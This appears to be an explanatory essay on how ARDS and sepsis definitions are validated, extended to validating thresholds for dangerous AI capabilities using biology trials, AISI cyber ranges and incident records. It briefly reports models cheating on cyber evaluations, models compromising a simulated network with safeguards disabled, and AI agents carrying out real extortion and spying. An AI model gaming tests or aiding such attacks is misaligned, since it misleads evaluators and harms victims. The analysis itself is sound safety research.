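Doctors can agree on how to apply a definition and still pick out the wrong patients. To check whether a definition picks out the right ones, researchers need evidence from outside it. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) and sepsis have no decisive test, so researchers use one of three imperfect reference standards.

| Reference standard | Question | Main weakness |
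|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Do patients who meet the definition die more often? | Patients die for many reasons |
| Tissue | Does the organ show the expected damage? | Doctors can rarely examine it until the patient has died |
| Expert diagnosis | Do experienced doctors reach the same diagnosis? | Experts may share a mistake |

Most large studies use death, because hospitals record it reliably.

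### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers usually report predictive validity as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a score that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1.

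Suppose two patients died, with scores of 2 and 5, and three survived, with scores of 1, 2 and 4. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in four pairs, the same score in one and the lower score in one. A tie counts as half, so the area is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) rate an area under the ROC curve of 0.6 to 0.7 as poor, 0.7 to 0.8 as adequate, 0.8 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. The area summarizes performance across all cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many patients are misclassified at the cut-off a definition uses.

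### The Berlin Definition

The panel behind the 2012 Berlin Definition of ARDS tested its draft on patient data before publishing it. Ranieri, Rubenfeld and colleagues believed no international panel in critical care had done this before (*Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, 2012).

The panel met for two days in Berlin in autumn 2011 and drafted mild, moderate and severe categories. Under the draft, a severe case needed an oxygen ratio of 100 or less and three further findings:

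- shadows in at least three of the four quarters of the chest radiograph
- a ventilator pressure of at least 10 cmH2O between breaths
- either stiff lungs or a large volume of exhaled air per minute, which suggests that much of each breath is wasted

The panel then pooled the records of 4,188 patients from four multicentre studies. It could not classify 518 of them because their ventilator pressure was missing from the records or too low. The table shows what the further findings added for the remaining patients.

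| Rule for "severe" | Patients who met it | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen ratio plus the further findings | 507 (14%) | 45% |
| Oxygen ratio alone | 1,031 (28%) | 45% |

Requiring the further findings halved the severe group without identifying patients at greater risk, so the panel dropped the requirement. Ranieri and colleagues accept that the findings may have failed because doctors read radiographs inconsistently or set ventilators differently, but they point out that the same problems would arise in ordinary practice.

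The panel also searched the data for stricter cut-offs. Among patients with a ratio of 100 or less, 52% of those with very stiff lungs or an even larger exhaled volume died, compared with 37% of the others. The panel reported this result but left the stricter cut-offs out of the definition because it had chosen them to fit those same patients.

The final categories predicted death only slightly better than the earlier American-European definition, with an area under the curve of 0.577 compared with 0.536. The death rate was 27% in mild cases, 32% in moderate and 45% in severe, but the categories were still weak predictors. In the published counts, a randomly chosen patient who died was in a more severe category than a randomly chosen survivor 39% of the time, in the same category 37% of the time and in a milder one 24% of the time.

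The whole gain came from one new cut-off, which separates moderate from severe cases. The earlier definition divided these patients only at an oxygen ratio of 200. Merging the Berlin Definition's moderate and severe groups recreates that division, and the area under the curve falls back to 0.536. The panel's new wording on timing, imaging and heart failure could not have affected the result much, because everyone in the data already met the earlier definition. For the same reason, the study could not show whether the new wording finds patients whom the old wording missed or excludes patients without ARDS.

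How well a definition predicts death depends heavily on the comparison group. In *Evaluating construct validity of computable acute respiratory distress syndrome definitions*, Sathe, Xian and colleagues (2023) applied a computerised version of the Berlin criteria to 765 adults in hospital with COVID-19. Of the 171 who met the criteria, 43% died, compared with 8% of the others, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.72. Separating patients with ARDS from less sick patients is easier than ranking ARDS patients by severity.

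The Berlin panel also had a smaller set of data, from 269 patients with detailed lung measurements, that reflected the disease more directly. On CT scans, the lungs of severe patients weighed about a third more than those of mild patients, as one would expect if fluid had leaked into them. Only one hospital measured the share of blood that passed through the lungs without picking up oxygen, which was 40% in severe cases and 21% in mild ones.

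### Patients whom the older sepsis criteria missed

Until 2016, the usual definition of sepsis was an infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Doctors call these the SIRS criteria, for systemic inflammatory response syndrome.

Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2015) tested these criteria on intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and newly failing organs, and so almost certainly had the condition. One in eight had fewer than two of the four signs, according to Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*. Many in this group were ill for a long time, and many died.

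This kind of test needs no decisive reference standard, only a group of cases that nobody would seriously dispute. Researchers count how many of those cases the criteria miss. The test doesn't measure false alarms, which requires a group of people who clearly don't have the condition. Centner, Schoettler and colleagues (2020) studied such a group at a German hospital in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, and found that 78% of 422 intensive care patients with no infection had at least two of the signs.

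*Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3* credits the 2015 study by Kaukonen and colleagues with prompting a new definition of sepsis, but the panel that wrote the definition had started work in January 2014. The study is also not independent evidence for the new definition, which requires an infection and organ dysfunction. Kaukonen and colleagues had selected their patients for much the same combination, so most of them were bound to meet the new criteria.

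### Sepsis-3 and the hospital records

The new panel's 19 members defined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a "dysregulated host response" to an infection, meaning that the body's own reaction damages its organs. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that no available test measures a dysregulated response. The panel therefore looked for criteria that would identify the organ dysfunction.

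Seymour and colleagues compared four candidates:

- **SIRS:** the four older signs
- **SOFA:** 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, based partly on blood tests
- **LODS:** a more complex organ failure score with statistical weights
- **qSOFA:** one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state

They built qSOFA themselves by searching for a few bedside signs that predicted death. Their main data came from 1.3 million visits to 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They counted a visit as a suspected infection if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which gave them 148,907 cases. They developed qSOFA on half of these cases and compared all four scores on the other half. The table shows the area under the curve for predicting death in hospital from each score combined with the patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses.

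| Predictor | In intensive care | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and other illnesses alone | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The panel chose a rise of at least two SOFA points as its criterion for organ dysfunction. LODS predicted patient outcomes at least as well, but SOFA was simpler and more doctors knew it. The panel recommended qSOFA only as a prompt to look for sepsis outside intensive care.

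Outside intensive care, a cut-off of two SOFA points was only slightly better than a cut-off of two of the older SIRS signs at separating patients who died from those who survived. Among patients who died, 68% had at least two SOFA points and 64% had at least two SIRS signs. Among survivors, 67% were below the cut-off for SOFA and 65% were below it for SIRS. In intensive care, 98% of patients who died had at least two SOFA points, but so did 90% of survivors. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that in samples this large, a difference can be statistically significant without mattering much to how doctors classify patients.

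Missing tests are another weakness. Outside intensive care, 74% of patients had no oxygen ratio on record and 62% had no result for bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails. The researchers counted missing results as normal, so a patient with a failing liver but no bilirubin test scored zero for liver problems. Doctors tend to order more tests for patients who look ill, so a high SOFA score may partly reflect what the doctor already suspected.

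The results held up reasonably well in four other sets of records from the United States and Germany, where the area under the ROC curve for qSOFA ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. *Prognostic accuracy of the SOFA score, SIRS criteria, and qSOFA score* (2017), a study of about 185,000 intensive care admissions in Australia and New Zealand, concluded that SIRS and qSOFA may be of limited use for predicting death among intensive care patients. PulmCCM's *Simple qSOFA score predicts sepsis as well as anything else* gives the study's areas as 0.75 for SOFA and 0.60 for qSOFA.

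The panel defined septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, by combining votes with data. In a Delphi process, 14 of 17 voting members agreed to define low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, because that was the figure hospitals most often recorded. Members then compared groups of patients in an international registry. Among patients who needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure and also had raised lactate, a sign of stressed cells, 42% died, compared with 30% of those who needed the drugs but had normal lactate and 26% of those with raised lactate alone. The panel voted 13 to 5 to require both raised lactate and the need for drugs in the definition.

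The combination also identified high-risk patients in other records, but their risk of death varied. Among patients who met it, the death rate was 54% in the Pennsylvania hospitals and 35% in a Californian hospital system.

### The Phoenix criteria for children

Sepsis-3 did not cover children, for whom doctors still had a definition from 2005. A panel had adapted it from the adult SIRS criteria in *International pediatric sepsis consensus conference*. *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024) describes how 35 experts from six continents replaced it.

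The panel first surveyed clinicians around the world. Most already used "sepsis" to mean an infection with life-threatening organ dysfunction, so the 2005 definition no longer matched their usage. A survey like this shows whether a new definition will describe the patients clinicians already have in mind, though not whether the clinicians are right.

In *Development and Validation of the Phoenix Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis*, Sanchez-Pinto, Bennett and colleagues (2024) then analysed more than 3.6 million visits in ten health systems in the United States, Colombia, Bangladesh, China and Kenya. They set aside three of the systems for testing. In the development data, doctors suspected an infection within the first day in 172,984 children, of whom 1.2% died. The researchers used statistical models to combine the best-performing parts of eight existing scores.

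Slides published by ACDIS, an American association for clinical documentation specialists, show that a model covering four organ systems predicted death about as well as one covering eight. The researchers kept the simpler model, which covers the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and brain.

When deaths are this rare, the area under the ROC curve can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 children die, and a score flags 80 of them along with 10% of the survivors. The area under its ROC curve can be high even though only 80 of the 1,070 flagged children, or 7%, die. Sanchez-Pinto and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. For a useless score, it equals the overall death rate, here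 about 0.01.

The slides give an area of 0.28 for the new score in richer hospitals and 0.37 at one poorer site. The 2005 criteria reached 0.16 and 0.18. An existing score, PELOD-2, reached 0.30 in the richer hospitals, slightly better than the new score, but only 0.22 at the poorer site. If the panel had used data from rich countries alone, it might have chosen a score that works badly in much of the world.

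The panel used a modified Delphi process to settle the final criteria, under which a child with a suspected infection has sepsis if the Phoenix score is at least 2. Among children who met these criteria, 7.1% died in richer settings and 28.5% in poorer ones. Death rates depend on the quality of care as well as the disease, so this fourfold difference is probably due in part to differences in treatment and in how ill children were when they arrived.

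Even a large study can leave considerable uncertainty about a rare outcome. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* covered 6,232 children, but only 60 died. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.28.

### Comparing the respiratory definition with lung tissue

The Berlin panel based its definition on diffuse alveolar damage, which Ranieri and colleagues name as the condition's hallmark in tissue. This is widespread injury to the air sacs, with swelling, inflammation, bleeding or a protein lining that blocks oxygen. A pathologist can see the damage under a microscope, but taking lung tissue from a patient on a ventilator is risky, so most of the evidence comes from autopsies.

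Thille, Esteban and colleagues (2013) compared the Berlin Definition with the results of 712 autopsies. Half of the patients, 356, met the definition when they died.

| Category at death | Had diffuse alveolar damage |
|---|---|
| Mild | 12% |
| Moderate | 40% |
| Severe | 58% |
| **All who met the definition** | **45%** |

The definition had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 63% for the damage. It missed few patients who had the damage, but more than half of the patients who met it did not have the injury the panel considered typical.

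This matters for drug trials. Suppose a drug repairs damaged air sacs and cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among patients with that damage, but does nothing for anyone else. If only 45% of the patients in a trial have the damage, the death rate falls by 4.5 percentage points instead of 10. The trial would need about five times as many patients to detect the effect, and researchers running a smaller trial might wrongly conclude that the drug does not work.

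Autopsies are a limited reference standard because they leave out everyone who survived, and the lungs may have changed between diagnosis and death. The share with the damage could therefore be higher or lower among all diagnosed patients. Still, the steady rise in that share from mild to severe cases suggests that the oxygen ratio tracks the injury, even though it cannot identify the injury in a particular patient.

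### Comparing sepsis definitions with bedside diagnosis

Researchers can also compare a definition with the judgment of the doctors treating the patient. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022), senior doctors in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, recorded a working diagnosis for every patient at 2 p.m. each day, without instructions on how to decide. They completed 7,291 questionnaires in a year.

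Sepsis-3 replaced SIRS with SOFA, but this made almost no difference to how well the definition matched the doctors' diagnoses. Both the SIRS-based definition and Sepsis-3 had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of 92%. For detecting when sepsis began, which matters most for treatment, sensitivity fell to about 55% and specificity to about 83%.

In a smaller check on 126 patients, the doctors agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis but only slightly on whether to suspect an infection, even though sepsis requires one. Lindner and colleagues conclude that suspicion of infection is an unclear concept. The doctors all worked in the same unit, so their high agreement on sepsis may reflect shared habits. The questionnaire also offered them the older definition's categories, such as "severe sepsis", which may have made it harder for Sepsis-3 to match their answers.

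Comparing a definition with expert judgment tests the definition only if the experts judge independently of it. In the COVID-19 study, Sathe and colleagues' computerised criteria agreed closely with manual classification of 175 patients (kappa 0.85), but the people classifying the patients were also applying the Berlin criteria. The agreement shows that a computer can apply the Berlin Definition, but it does not show whether the definition identifies the right patients.

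### Predicting death and identifying a disease

Critics of these validations object that a criterion can predict death without being related to the disease. In Seymour and colleagues' data, the age, sex, race and other illnesses of patients outside intensive care alone predicted death with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69, though none of these is a sign of sepsis. Adding age to the definition would probably have improved its predictions, but being 80 doesn't mean that a patient with an infection has sepsis.

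Centner and colleagues tested the objection by including patients without infections, who by definition cannot have sepsis. SOFA predicted death better in these patients (area under the curve 0.85) than in infected patients (0.75). At least two SOFA points were recorded for 88% of the uninfected patients and 99% of the infected ones. SOFA therefore seems to measure how ill a patient is, whatever the cause.

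The COVID-19 study by Sathe and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They relaxed the Berlin criteria in steps, first including patients on high-flow oxygen, then those with shadows in only one lung, and finally dropping the imaging requirement. The area under the curve for predicting death rose from 0.72 to 0.76, and patients met the criteria a median of 2 hours after admission instead of 15. A panel that judged the criteria only by how well they predicted death would have removed the imaging requirement. But without an image, doctors cannot tell whether both lungs are affected, which helps distinguish ARDS from other causes of low oxygen.

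A disease can also be real and serious without having the highest death rate. In the Mannheim unit, 5.9% of patients whose worst diagnosis was sepsis died in intensive care, compared with 19.5% of those whose worst diagnosis was inflammation without infection. If treatment for sepsis improved further, its link with death would weaken even though the disease had not changed.

Centner and colleagues then estimated how strongly a valid sepsis criterion should correlate with death: 0.10 in infected patients and zero in uninfected ones. Only the old rule of two SIRS signs fitted both figures. This part of their argument is weak. They derived the 0.10 by assuming that infected patients with at least two SOFA points had sepsis, which is the assumption in dispute. Organ failure also kills people who have no infection, so a good measure of it should correlate with death in both groups. The test was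 also easy to pass, since on the usual calculation a coin toss with no correlation in either group would narrowly have fitted.

Ranieri and colleagues write that predictive validity is only one test of a definition, and that the Berlin Definition is not a tool for predicting outcomes. Their panel left out age and the failure of other organs, which might have improved the predictions, because they are not specific to ARDS. The Sepsis-3 panel likewise judged its criteria on clarity, cost, speed and fit with current biology, as well as on how well they predicted deaths.

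Death is also more relevant to sepsis than to many diseases, because the panel defined sepsis as life-threatening. A criterion unrelated to death would fail to capture that. In a hospital press release quoted in CIDRAP's *New pediatric sepsis criteria shift focus to organ dysfunction*, Sanchez-Pinto made the similarly limited claim that the children's criteria were better than the old ones at finding infected children "at higher risk of poor outcomes".

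This defence works best for how the Berlin panel used its data. The panel started from a description of the disease, proposed criteria that fitted it, and then used data on deaths to discard the ones that added nothing. Because the panel had already chosen the candidates, this step could not introduce an unrelated criterion. The qSOFA developers gave the data a larger role by using a statistical model to choose the signs, which is a good reason to treat qSOFA as a warning rather than a definition.

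The defenders have a weaker answer to Centner and colleagues. They can say that the SOFA criterion applies only to patients with a suspected infection, so the uninfected patients would never count as having sepsis. But doctors would then have to rely on their suspicion of infection to distinguish sepsis from every other cause of organ failure, and the Mannheim doctors agreed least on that judgment. Singer and colleagues note that laboratory cultures are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases. More records of deaths would not settle the remaining cases, because the doubt is about whether those patients had an infection.

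## What can stand in for outcomes in AI

Researchers could check, if imperfectly, the definitions of sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome against hospital deaths. A panel that defines dangerous AI capabilities has almost no catastrophes to check its definitions against, and a good threshold would help prevent them.

A short record without attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that models able to help with a catastrophic attack have been available for three years and no such attack has happened. If the true rate were one attack a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Ruling out a rate above one a century with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

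### When safeguards hide the danger

When a threshold works, the safeguards it triggers also remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose a model above the threshold would lead to 100 serious incidents a year without safeguards, and a model below it would lead to 10. The company adds safeguards to the more dangerous model that prevent 90% of its incidents, so each model now leads to 10 a year. Someone who compared these counts would conclude that the threshold was useless, even though the safeguards it triggered had prevented 90 incidents a year.

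If models above the threshold would cause R times as much misuse as models below it, and safeguards on the former stop a share e of that misuse, the records will show

observed ratio = R × (1 − e)

In the example, the ratio is 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. If the safeguards stopped 95% of the misuse, the ratio would be 0.5, and the more dangerous model would look safer.

Medicine has this problem whenever doctors act on a warning sign. In the 1990s, American researchers trained computer programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program learned that asthma lowered the risk. The records showed this pattern because doctors considered asthma so dangerous in these patients that they often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that relied on the program's predictions and sent asthma patients home would have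 withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Medical researchers can sometimes find untreated patients, for instance in records from before a treatment existed. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that first appears behind safeguards may therefore become available without them within a year, and its effects would then be easier to see. Waiting that long for evidence is tolerable for common crimes but not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

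### A stand-in that misled doctors

When the real outcome is rare or slow to appear, medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. Its organisers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo.

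Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of 755 patients taking them died (8.3%) over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats did predict death. But the drugs could also set off more dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart, and a count of extra beats did not capture that risk. Without the placebo group, doctors might not have noticed the harm, because they expected some of these patients to die anyway.

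A capability test can fail in the same way. Models that score higher on a biology test may well be more dangerous on average, but lowering one model's score does not necessarily make it safer. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but not necessarily a durable one, because users could train the models further. A panel that tested only the filtered model might be reassured by a low score that an attacker could later raise.

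Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because blood pressure and stroke rates both fell in trials of many different drugs. To trust an AI test in the same way, researchers would need cases in which they had measured both the test result and the real harm.

### Trials with novices

Several companies define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps a novice, and a randomised trial can measure that directly. The largest public trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

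Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had to work out the methods and materials themselves. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

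The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In a combined analysis designed after the main one, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

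These intervals are too wide to show whether the models had crossed a threshold that a panel might set, such as a doubling of the success rate. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

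Every model in the trial was also more than 15 months old by December 2026. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may make these mistakes less often. People may also have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

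The trial is more useful as a check on written tests. Models of that generation outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they made little clear difference to whether novices could finish the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models could therefore have crossed a threshold based on those benchmarks alone without giving most novices the kind of help the threshold was meant to detect.

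One trial cannot show how benchmark scores relate to novices' success. If researchers repeated it every year with the same tasks and newer models, a panel could see whether novices did better with higher-scoring models. The trial would still cover only part of making a weapon, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

### Simulated company networks

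A cyber test can cover more of an attack, because evaluators can build a whole computer network and let a model try to break in. AISI has published several such tests. The simplest, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor on it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed the whole attack for the first time.

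| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the newer version of Mythos Preview come from a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

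Zero Energy is much harder than the older networks. AISI designed it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network follows many recommended practices and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models' goal was to take control of the research division's Windows systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they did their own security research and devised new techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

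These results can validate a company's judgment about whether a model has the ability its threshold describes. OpenAI's Critical level includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction, which is close to what AISI tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test can also distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

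It is less certain that the models could do the same to a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders and no person or AI responded to alarms. The April test also didn't penalize models for setting off alerts. Adding active defenders could change the result considerably, because the NCSC says the AI-driven attacks it has seen in practice are noisy and easy to detect. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing against such defenders.

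Zorz lists several other conditions that made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

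Other test conditions may have lowered the results. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Repeated runs on one network can also give a false sense of precision. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, but only on Zero Energy, just as twelve readings from one patient describe only that patient. Zero Energy is a small network with no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment, so it may be a poor guide to a bank or a hospital. GPT-6 Astra's score also excludes unfinished runs, so it could be too high if the model was failing in them.

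*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports more mixed results from a different test, which involved attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top category.

Models can also score well by cheating. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A panel would need to read the records of successful runs to make sure the model had carried out the attack rather than exploited a flaw in the test.

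New networks also take time to build. Zero Energy took five months, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the length would double in the time it takes to build another network like Zero Energy.

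A panel could make the simulations more informative by having professional penetration testers attempt them too. Companies hire these testers to attack their networks, so their success against real organisations is on record. If testers who usually get into real companies needed three weeks to solve Zero Energy, a model's 15 hours would be stronger evidence that it could get into them too. The panel could then add a defending team and measure how much the success rates of the model and the professionals fell.

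### Crime and incident records

Real outcomes are plentiful for cybercrime, unlike for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures showing 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Fraud, data theft and extortion happen often enough to test a threshold properly, but attacks that shut down a power grid or a water system do not.

With numbers this large, chance is a minor problem compared with other causes of change. Crime can rise because criminals find a new scam or a popular program has a serious flaw, and recorded crime can rise because more victims report it. Few records include whether an attacker used an AI model, or which one.

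British officials' statements in autumn 2026 show how hard the trend is to read. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be true if attackers had started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if the later statement drew on newer reports.

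The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The timing is roughly consistent with open-weight models having caught up with the closed models of early 2026, but better hacking software could explain the rise without any change in the models. AISI also cautioned that its measurements of the gap between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

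Records of individual cases allow a more direct check. Jackson and colleagues describe two serious cases from 2025. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payments of up to $500,000. A Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against companies and government agencies.

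Both cases came before any model had completed The Last Ones, so the cyber floor, which a model reaches at its first complete attack, would have missed the models involved. Researchers checked the older sepsis criteria in the same way, by counting undisputed cases that the criteria missed. Two cases are too few to reject the floor, and it is meant to catch models that can attack without human direction. But the cases do suggest that a model can contribute to serious crime well before it can complete a long attack alone.

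### Expert risk models

A risk model can connect test results to harm when nobody has observed the connection. But a precise total can make guesses look like measurements. The table sorts the main inputs to Anterola and colleagues' calculation of expected cyber harm.

| Input | Basis | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | Complaints in 2024 | Counted, but incomplete |
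| Worldwide harm from cybercrime | Victim surveys in Britain and the United States, and global security spending | Estimated from data, with wide uncertainty |
| The model's ability | Results on The Last Ones | Measured in a simulation |
| Share of harm from each type of attack | The researchers' judgment | Assumed |
| AI's effect on the number and success of attacks | The researchers' judgment | Assumed |
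| Effect of restricting access to the model | The researchers' judgment | Assumed |

The worldwide estimate of $500 billion is about 30 times the FBI's figure. It covers more countries, and it includes unreported crimes and money spent on defence. The measured inputs are the amount of crime and what a model can do in a simulation. A panel most needs to know how the model's capabilities affect the amount of crime, but that effect is assumed.

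A risk model makes predictions that people could check. Anterola and colleagues calculate an added harm of $67.9 billion a year, about 14% of the worldwide total. An increase of that size would be hard to see in the overall figures, because losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third between 2023 and 2024 alone. Predictions about particular crimes would be easier to test. For example, experts could forecast how many British companies will report extortion attacks next year, and a panel could give more weight to those whose forecasts were closest.

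Hong and colleagues' trial is a rare check of this kind. Before the results came in, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of novices would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters overestimated the novices and probably the AI models too. This is a reason for caution about biological risk models, which depend on similar judgments, although one trial with wide intervals does not discredit expert forecasts.

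### A study that could start now

Researchers could already test whether models above a cyber threshold appear more often in recorded cases of serious misuse than models below it. Before looking at any cases, they would decide what counts as serious, such as a break-in followed by data theft or extortion. They would also use the same test and harness to sort all the models into those above and below the threshold, because companies' own thresholds differ.

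A simple count would mislead, since a popular model will appear in more incidents of every kind. The researchers would need to know what share of all use, q, goes to models above the threshold. If those models lead to R times as many incidents for the same amount of use, their expected share of incidents is

share = R × q / (R × q + 1 − q)

If they account for 20% of use and R is 2, their share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. The study would have to distinguish 33% from the 20% expected if the threshold made no difference. The table gives the approximate number of incidents needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

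| Incidents for the same amount of use (R) | Above-threshold models have 20% of use | Above-threshold models have 5% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 250 | 780 |
| Twice as many | 80 | 220 |
| Three times as many | 30 | 70 |

The FBI alone receives hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, but a study of 80 to 220 incidents could include only those that are independent and in which investigators can identify the model. The criminal who attacked 17 organisations chose a model once, so those attacks should count as one case. If investigators can identify the model in only one case out of five, 80 usable cases would require about 400 investigations.

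Safeguards could hide the difference here too. Suppose models above the threshold would lead to five times as much misuse, but their safeguards stop 60% of it. The observed ratio would be 5 × 0.4 = 2, which researchers could detect with 80 incidents if these models had 20% of use. If the safeguards stopped 80%, the ratio would be 1 and no number of incidents would be enough. The researchers should therefore also count attempts that companies blocked and analyse open-weight models separately.

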